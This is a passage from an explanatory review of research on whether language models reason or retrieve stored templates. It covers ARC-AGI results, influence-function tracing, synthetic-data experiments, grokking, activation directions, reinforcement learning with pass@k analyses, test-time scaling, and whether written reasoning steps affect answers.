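Controlling what a model has practised is more informative. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate maths problems, so they could train a model on some kinds and test it on others. They tested three ways of going beyond the training problems.

The simplest way to alter a problem is to make it bigger, such as by having a model trained to count rectangles in an octagon count them in a 12-sided figure. Another is to combine two skills that the model learned separately. The hardest alteration makes the usual method impractical. For example, a model might be trained to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases. The test problem is then to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. There are too many cases to go through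 when $n$ is large, but there is a shortcut. Three letters give $3^n$ words, and only the three words that repeat a single letter need more copies than are available, so the answer is $3^n - 3$.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time. Accuracy rose by an average of 38 points on familiar problems and 19 points on somewhat harder ones, according to a summary by Dziri (2025), one of the researchers. On logic puzzles, the gains were 61 and 53 points. Learning two skills separately rarely helped much on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed close to zero on most problems that needed a new method. In one case, training on the standard method removed the model's original ability to solve some unusual matrix problems.

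These results fit the retrieval view, but they come from a small model with very little training. Training a model on 1,000 problems of one or two kinds teaches it one or two methods, and a student drilled the same way might also keep using them.

Four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, also fell from nearly perfect scores to nearly zero as the problems got larger. Sun and colleagues looked at why R1 failed to find the rank of larger matrices. Its arithmetic was, if anything, more accurate on these, but calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning to under 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. R1 seems to have had a suitable procedure and stopped using it, which neither side of the dispute would have predicted. All four models are older than the ones that now solve nearly all of FrontierMath, a set of far harder problems.

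### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI is the longest-running attempt to build a test that nobody can pass from memory. Chollet designed it around his distinction between stored programs and new ones. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the official test puzzles private.

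The third version consists of small video games without instructions. As the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of possible actions, and must discover both the rules and the goal. For each completed level, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a good human player took and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels also count for more.

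| Test | Release | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3, 75.7% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% (November 2026) |

The 3% score for o3 comes from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Mowshowitz reports the two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Between those results, in December 2025, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the second version. Models took five years to do well on the first version, under two years on the second, and about six months on the third.

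Scores on the third version also depend heavily on the set-up. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and ARC Prize reports separate results for set-ups that use each company's own memory features. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize defended the standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That set-up is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapted score is more informative about whether a model can handle novelty at all, because a model can lose points on the standard set-up by forgetting its earlier reasoning even if it is able to reason through the problem.

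Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on the standard set-up is the score a player would get by finishing every level with about 12% more actions than a good human player. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

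### Training for the format

These rises would be weaker evidence of new capabilities if developers had trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how they could do this. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any private puzzle will resemble one the model has practised on, so a stored template may be enough to solve it.

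ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the right ARC colours, and the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The model had certainly learned about ARC, but it could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages, so this doesn't show that anyone trained it on millions of puzzles.

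The 2025 ARC competition suggests how much deliberate preparation can raise scores. The winning team from Nvidia used a model with only 4 billion parameters, generated puzzles for it to practise on, and trained it further on each test puzzle's examples. It scored 24% on the second version, eight times o3's score. A large lab could have prepared much more, so the rise to 95.8% is poor evidence that models became better at unfamiliar problems in general. The rise does show that a model can solve private puzzles whose answers it can't have stored.

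ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for. Only 25 games are public, and ARC Prize made the 110 private ones deliberately different. It also considered a new game probably too similar to an old one if one program could solve both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. In early trials, researchers studied three public games and then built a set of instructions and tools around Claude Opus 4.6. The setup raised the model's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Preparing for the public games alone is therefore unlikely to explain near-perfect scores on the private ones.

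A lab could still have generated thousands of games in the same format, and outsiders can't tell whether any did. If one did, its models would have learned general habits, such as trying each action and noting what changes. Those habits are templates in a sense, but people also develop them over years of playing video games. Someone who uses that experience to master an unfamiliar game quickly has still worked out its rules.

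A more serious limit is that every ARC game is tightly bounded, with fixed mechanics and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. The games are more varied than the original puzzles, which *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticised as a very specific kind of problem, with one correct solution and a simplest rule to find. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model generally intelligent.

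The low scores at each launch don't settle the matter either, because ARC Prize designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A low first score therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the problems, not just a model's ability before developers could train for the test. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the standard set-up, yet OpenAI reports that the model had beaten a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. As a sequel, the game is more like the near-familiar chess positions than the random ones. A better test would use a new kind of problem not selected for being hard for models, and would record how people and models did on it before any developer had seen it.

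## Tracing a model's answers to its training data

A model's score on altered problems doesn't show what it learned its solutions from. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by estimating which training documents affected an answer, by training models on artificial data whose contents they fully know, and by examining the values a network computes as it runs.

### Estimating a document's influence

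The obvious way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to train the model again without it and see how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. For a document $d$ and an answer $a$, the estimate is

$$I(d, a) = g_a^{\top} H^{-1} g_d$$

Here $g_d$ lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss on the document, and $g_a$ is the same list for the answer. The score is high if the parameter changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer more probable. $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the data tightly constrains. For a model with 35 billion parameters, $H$ would have more than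 $10^{21}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it as well.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the training text for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). For each model, they ranked these documents by their influence on 40 factual answers, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 answers to simple mathematical problems. The problems involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations. The models wrote out their steps, and each could solve at least 80% of each type of problem it was given.

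Ruis and colleagues found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger, among the 500 most influential documents. The larger model's figure is probably lower because its questions were more obscure. They found the answer to a mathematical question only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

The mathematical answers depended more on documents that showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included at least one that gave the formula or implemented it in code, compared with 16 questions for the smaller model. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that helped with one question tended to help with others of the same type with different numbers. This mostly didn't happen with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. Individual documents usually had less influence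 on mathematical answers than on factual ones, especially in the larger model.

### Answers, templates and missing documents

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". That is right if retrieval means recalling a stored answer. But finding a slope only takes putting four numbers into $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, and a model that had stored this formula as a template would also depend on documents that show it. These questions are like the taxi problem with new prices, not the one in which the taxi turns a corner. The result is therefore good evidence that models use stored templates as well as stored answers, but weak evidence that they do more.

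The small influence of each document is also consistent with the model using a template. If thousands of web pages give the slope formula, removing one of them changes almost nothing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy, where only removing the whole group would have a measurable effect. In the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. One would expect the opposite if the mathematical answers drew on a wider range of documents, though Ruis and colleagues think the difference may be noise.

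The absence of answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the sample may have contained few of them. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions. For 13 of the 20, they found individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents that weren't among the most influential. They found only three such steps in total for the slope and equation questions. The arithmetic results are therefore the best evidence that models don't rely on stored answers. Ruis and colleagues accept that the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple sums.

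### Checking the estimates

Researchers can check influence estimates on small models by training them without the data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained networks like GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They tested whether influence methods identified those sentences. In the largest grammar experiment, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern reached 86% for one pattern but only 30% for another. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

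Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct and "the boy hurt herself" isn't. For facts, about two thirds of the top sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, such as Paris without France.

A model may also learn a fact from sentences that don't state it. The Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 facts that its training text supported. After the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and many that mentioned only one, a retrained model still got about 400 of them right. The test was multiple choice, so some of these may have been good guesses based on related facts. Still, the contrast between facts that come from one document and methods that come from many is too simple.

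The methods work better than chance. When Ruis and colleagues removed highly ranked documents from a model's finetuning data, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for such methods, the methods beat a simple word search at tracing facts once the tests no longer rewarded matching words. An influence ranking is best treated as noisy evidence about groups of documents. The difference between facts and mathematics in the Cohere models is more reliable than any of the percentages.

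Evidence from larger models is scarce. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. They found that larger models draw on text with a more abstract connection to the answer, which is some evidence that scaling brings new capabilities. But influence studies focused on reasoning don't seem to have gone beyond 35 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 67 million parameters, so that they could check their results, and trained 270 versions of it.

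### More templates than a model can store

With artificial data, researchers know what a model was trained on and don't have to estimate it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates school word problems of the kind Zhu and colleagues used to test extra depth. To solve one, the model has to identify which of the problem's many linked quantities it needs and calculate them in a workable order. All arithmetic wraps around at 23 to keep the calculations easy.

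Problems that take 21 steps have at least 90 trillion solution templates, not counting differences in numbers, names or sentence order. The model, a version of GPT-2, had about 100 million parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models of this type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives this model a capacity of about 360 million bits. Identifying one template among 90 trillion takes about 46 bits, so the model could store roughly 8 million templates, fewer than one in a million of the total.

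Ye and colleagues also excluded every test template from the training data. The model still solved 99% of the 21-step problems and almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. Its training problems had at most 21 steps, yet it solved 94% of problems with 28 steps and 83% of those with 32.

This is much better evidence of reasoning than the slope questions, because the model had to combine familiar steps in an order that no stored template supplied. Even if it had stored one general method for all these problems, as a sceptic could argue, retrieving that method would let it solve problems unlike any it had seen, which the retrieval view was supposed to rule out.

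However, the method wasn't perfectly general. The model's score on 32-step problems implies that it made about 20 times as many mistakes per step as on 21-step problems. At the 21-step error rate, it would have solved 99% of the 32-step problems.

The training was also unusually favourable, since the model saw only correct, fully worked solutions to one kind of problem. When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o five solved examples each, neither got more than 57% right at any solution length of 11 steps or more, compared with about a third for always answering zero. These much larger models hadn't learned the skill from ordinary text, though both are now old.

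Researchers have also changed the training data to see what helps. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes small models trained on every fact individually but on only some of the facts in worked chains of reasoning. A mixture of single facts and chains could teach them better than either alone. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that initial training on abstract procedures made later training on language, code and mathematics more effective. This result doesn't rely on influence estimates, and it supports the view of Ruis and colleagues that examples of procedures matter.

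### From memorising to a general rule

A model may memorise its training examples before it learns a general rule. Power and colleagues reported this delayed switch, called grokking, in 2022 in small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. Researchers who examined such networks found that a general method for addition had begun to form before scores on new examples improved, so the switch was less sudden than it looked.

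In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) explain the delay as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained networks of many sizes on half of all possible division questions for a given prime. To measure how long memorising alone takes, they also trained networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise.

The smallest networks learned neither the examples nor the rule. Medium-sized ones learned the rule without delay. Large ones memorised the examples first and found the rule later, because the time needed to memorise falls faster with size than the time needed to generalise. By one of Song and Ye's formulas, memorising data that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes through the data, compared with 37 for data that fills a tenth. The size at which memorising and generalising took equal time was a good guide to where consistent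 grokking began, although it was typically about 48% too high.

A larger model can therefore memorise faster and still learn the general rule. A test midway through training would show only memorised answers and be a poor guide to what the model eventually learns. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. But Song and Ye's medium-sized networks generalised immediately even when they had the capacity to memorise everything, so limited capacity isn't the only reason models learn a rule.

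Large language models may not behave in the same way. Song and Ye's networks trained repeatedly on a few thousand examples, and one exact rule could answer every question. Language models also learn facts that no rule supplies, such as the year a library opened. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become useful as developers run out of new text, because it comes from more training on the same data. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern (2024) goes further and proposes training extremely large models on small, varied datasets to push them towards general solutions, but rates this idea "unlikely" to be right.

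### Reasoning and recall inside the network

If reasoning and recall are different processes, it should be possible to tell them apart inside a model. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for questions that need recall from the average for questions that need reasoning. The result is a direction, and each question's position along it is a single number.

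In four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this number separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and languages. It also correlated with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed, at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues then shifted the activations along this direction while the models answered. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2's score on the reasoning questions in one exam from 29% to 45%, but raised its score on school maths by less than 2 points. Pushing towards recall lowered scores more on the GSM-Symbolic problems, which vary the names and numbers, than on the original problems. The researchers suspect the models had memorised some of the originals.

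These interventions are more informative than the separation alone because they changed the models' answers. But the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention and chose its direction according to whether a dataset needed reasoning or recall. The gains might therefore come from something less specific than reasoning, such as better-formatted answers.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) re-examined the claim using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 400 questions, half of them mathematics and half trivia. A single direction in the model's activations sorted all but one of the questions correctly, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the activations. However, a classifier that used only the words of the questions was right 96% of the time. The direction may therefore mostly register that a question sounds like mathematics, and a model could do that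 and still answer from a stored template.

Nabi also examined a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning on school maths. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but it had turned by roughly 60 degrees on average. So researchers who find a reasoning direction in one model can't assume it keeps its meaning after further training. Nabi tested only one small model, and doesn't claim to have shown whether the model's method of reasoning changed.

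A stronger test is to damage a model's recall and see whether it can still reason. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They expected parts of the network used for many texts to strongly affect the average loss, and parts used for only one memorised passage to hardly affect it. They removed the components with the least effect from three layers and tested the model again.

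| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model kept its logical reasoning but lost nearly all its recitation, so the two depend at least partly on different components. Its mathematics declined even more than its factual recall. In one school problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model up to 20 + 80 + 160, then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums or components that only exact calculation uses, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which.

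## Whether reinforcement learning and longer thinking add new abilities

The change Nabi found inside a small model after reinforcement learning doesn't show whether the model learned to solve anything new. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by counting the problems a model can solve before and after this training. If the training only makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, then Raschka is right that later training gives access to what the model learned in pretraining.

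### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, and it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. The checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It normally ignores the steps in between.
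3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

In GRPO, a widely used version of this training, the comparison in step 3 gives each attempt a weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, the program sets all the weights to zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that ordinary training therefore can't use the very problems that would extend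 a model's range.

### Why researchers count many attempts

A rise in the average score could mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the old ones more often. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 goes up by 59 points and pass@256 by only 8. A problem that the model can never solve has a pass@k of zero for every $k$, so training that enables the model to solve it should raise pass@256 as well as pass@1.

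Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every benchmark, in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

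On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the original model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue's team also tested whether the original model would have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, and found that the original model predicted those solutions about as well as the more probable of its own. This fits the idea that training only selects from solutions the original model could already produce, but the team checked just two problems.

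Training on another model's solutions did extend a model's range. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts. So pass@k can detect new abilities, and further training doesn't always reduce it. The result doesn't explain how R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, came to write solutions that Qwen couldn't.

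### Evidence that training reaches new problems

Yue and colleagues won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, but other groups have since challenged their conclusion. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model is learning to solve new problems. Once a model gets one attempt in eight right on a problem, its estimated pass@256 there is practically 100% and can't rise further. Most ordinary training goes to such problems. Training on them still makes the model favour a few kinds of solution, so it can lose rare solutions to other problems.

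Yuan's team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems, going through the set 20 times. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but the model lost a larger number that it had been able to solve. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, pass@1 on two harder tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. (GRPO's weights would all be zero there. Their set-up scores a wrong answer as −1, so it can presumably still make failed attempts less probable.)

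This is a good reason not to treat a falling average as proof that the model learned nothing new. Evidence that it did learn something new also has a weakness, because failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.2% fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The original model would therefore solve some of the "newly solved" problems if researchers ran it again.

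Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding help from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at or just beyond the model's limit. The stronger model wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the researchers trained the weaker model on the solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the originals, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed a test problem in every attempt, 226 became solvable.

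This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because the models also imitated a teacher, and Yue's team had already found that imitating a stronger model extends what a model can solve. Still, the models needed notably little imitation, as each saw only 60 to 103 worked solutions in total.

One of the original models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and only 17% in 256 attempts. DeepSeek reports 86% for a single attempt on the same exam. The test set-up probably cut off the model's long answers or failed to read them. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. For another model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but 86 are listed.

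Tool use might give reinforcement learning more to discover, because a model can use the result of one search to choose the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it first has to look up who directed the film. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 search questions and tested it on 100 that needed two linked searches. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved five that the original had missed, and missed one that the original had solved. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

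Zhai's team conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what an agent can do. But if each of the six differences were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three, so a few changes in each direction seem normal. The comparison with imitation is stronger. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine linked-search questions that a copy trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions missed, and missed one that the copy solved.

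Even here, the researchers' explanation is that training shifted probability towards search strategies the original model already had. If they are right, training enabled the model to solve new problems without giving it new strategies.

### Why the results conflict

The studies are easier to reconcile if we consider a model's rarely solved problems separately. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looks at problems that the original model solves in less than 10% of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. These problems contribute a lot to pass@256, but when training uses eight attempts at a time, often none of them succeeds, so there is no success to reward.

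| Success rate per attempt | Chance that eight attempts all fail | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 23% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| 12.5% | 34% | Over 99.9% |

Training on easier problems also changes the parameters that the model uses for harder ones. If this lowers a problem's success rate from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 on that problem falls by less than a point, but pass@256 falls by about 70 points. A model's average score can therefore rise a lot even as it stops solving many problems that it used to solve occasionally.

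In Zhou's experiments, ordinary training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on olympiad problems from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou then changed the training to keep the model close to its original behaviour on problems the original model had failed eight times. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. In a single run, stopping ordinary training after 300 of 1,000 steps also raised pass@256 from 69.1% to 70.2%, without reducing pass@1. This agrees with what Yuan's team saw when they trained for too long.

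The counts behind Zhou's explanation are less convincing. One table lists about 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones alone, but another lists about 201 in total. The tables may cover different sets of problems. The overall scores, which Zhou averaged over three training runs, don't depend on these counts.

Pass@256 rises if the model learns to solve more problems during training than it loses the ability to solve. Yue's team tested models after ordinary training, which tends to eliminate rare solutions. Cai's team supplied successes on the hard problems, so there was something to reward. Zhou's change prevents some of the losses, though Zhou acknowledges that it can't produce solutions the original model lacks. The fall in pass@256 therefore comes from common training methods, not from a limit on reinforcement learning in general. There is still little evidence that reinforcement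 learning creates new kinds of solution without outside help, and nearly all of it comes from models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Ability or lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 would include it 64% of the time. If the original models succeeded this way, their lead at large $k$ would mean little.

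Yue and colleagues read the solutions to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck. They took the school maths problems that the original model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six, compared with four of six for the trained model. The programming results also followed the same pattern, and a program can't easily pass a full set of tests by chance. So most of the successes probably weren't luck, though six AIME problems is a small sample.

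It is still strange to call one sound solution in 200 attempts an ability. Few teachers would say a student could solve a problem if the student got it right once in 200 tries and couldn't tell which try was right. Pass@256 measures what a model can achieve when a reliable checker picks out the right answer. Without a checker, people often take the most common answer, so a right answer that comes up 1% of the time will usually be missed.

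Reliability also matters more on longer problems. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 170,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is only 0.15%. If training raises each step to 95%, the model finishes 60% of the time. By Yue's reasoning the training taught nothing new, because the model could already do each step some of the time, yet it can now do a task it would almost never have completed before. Most of the pass@k studies use exam problems, which are too short to show much of this effect.

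Some of what a model learns from its rare successes carries over to other problems. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) collected logic questions that a model got wrong on its direct answer but right in at least one of eight further samples. They then trained the model on one correct response to each question. With one answer per question, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on new questions from one test rose from 50% to 63%. For Llama and another model, Mistral, a single answer after training was right about as often as at least one of two to four answers had been before training.

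Because the questions are multiple-choice, some of the training examples may have been right by luck, but luck can't explain better first answers on questions kept out of training. The trained models also correctly answered some questions that the original models had missed in every sample. Qwen2.5-7B gained only 0.3 points, partly because retrying fixed few of its failures, which left it few examples to learn from.

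*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved performance by changing the probabilities of the final output, but did not change the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model already has, at least in arithmetic.

### Thinking for longer

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use more test-time compute, usually by writing a longer chain of thought. Researchers call this test-time scaling. It can improve performance substantially. For example, GPT-5 made far better chess moves after reasoning at length.

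Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes gains up to the amount of computation a model used per task in training from gains beyond it. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on a problem during training. It may do better with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000 and then gain nothing from a million. Tillman thinks there is good evidence that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were like this. If the model keeps improving at a million tokens, it shows what Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". (To stop a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure, Tillman sets the limit at the point below which 99% of the training computation was spent.)

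Tillman proposes measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is how far past the training limit a model can go before it stops improving. The slope is how quickly it improves past the limit, compared with the trend below it. Suppose a model scores 60% at the limit, and the earlier trend would take it to 70% with twice the computation. If it reaches only 65%, the slope is 0.5.

Compute extrapolation bears on the dispute over retrieval because Kambhampati's group expected models to do worse on problems that needed longer solutions than those in training. A model that keeps making progress well past the lengths it was trained on must have learned something more general than those solutions, even if that is only how to keep track of what it has tried and recognise a promising step.

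That might still be a modest kind of generality. A model could improve just by trying the same known methods more times and noticing when one works, which is close to running pass@k inside a single answer. Tillman expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. The same may be true of large teams of agents, which can also use more computation than any training task did.

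Evidence on how far this goes is hard to get. Tillman believes labs only began to master it in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can see that a model does better with more tokens, but they usually don't know how many it used in training, so they can't tell which kind of scaling they are observing.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers shouldn't assume a model works through a problem in its chain of thought, even if longer chains improve its answers. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

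The researchers' best evidence comes from models trained on mazes together with step-by-step records of A*, a standard search algorithm, which let them check every step the models wrote. The models often found the right path even after writing invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record described the wrong maze. These models found the path about as often as those trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records, which suggests that the records' consistency helped more than their meaning.

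Reinforcement learning made the models' paths more accurate, including in models trained on swapped records, but the written steps of those models remained mostly invalid. This isn't surprising when the reward depends only on the final answer. The length of the steps was also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. When the researchers removed all the walls, so that a model only had to cross an open grid, it often wrote extremely long records and sometimes reached its length limit.

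Other groups have also found that models' answers don't always depend on the content of their written reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. It also cites work from Northeastern University and Berkeley, which found that 30–60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had little causal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half of the steps hardly lowered accuracy.

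These results rule out the idea that every written step contributes to the answer, but they don't show that the content never matters. The maze models learned one narrow task, and a model may be able to use meaningless tokens for extra computation on a small problem but not on a long one. The 30–60% figure also leaves a large share of steps that did affect the answer. And GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, which suggests that what the model wrote made a difference.

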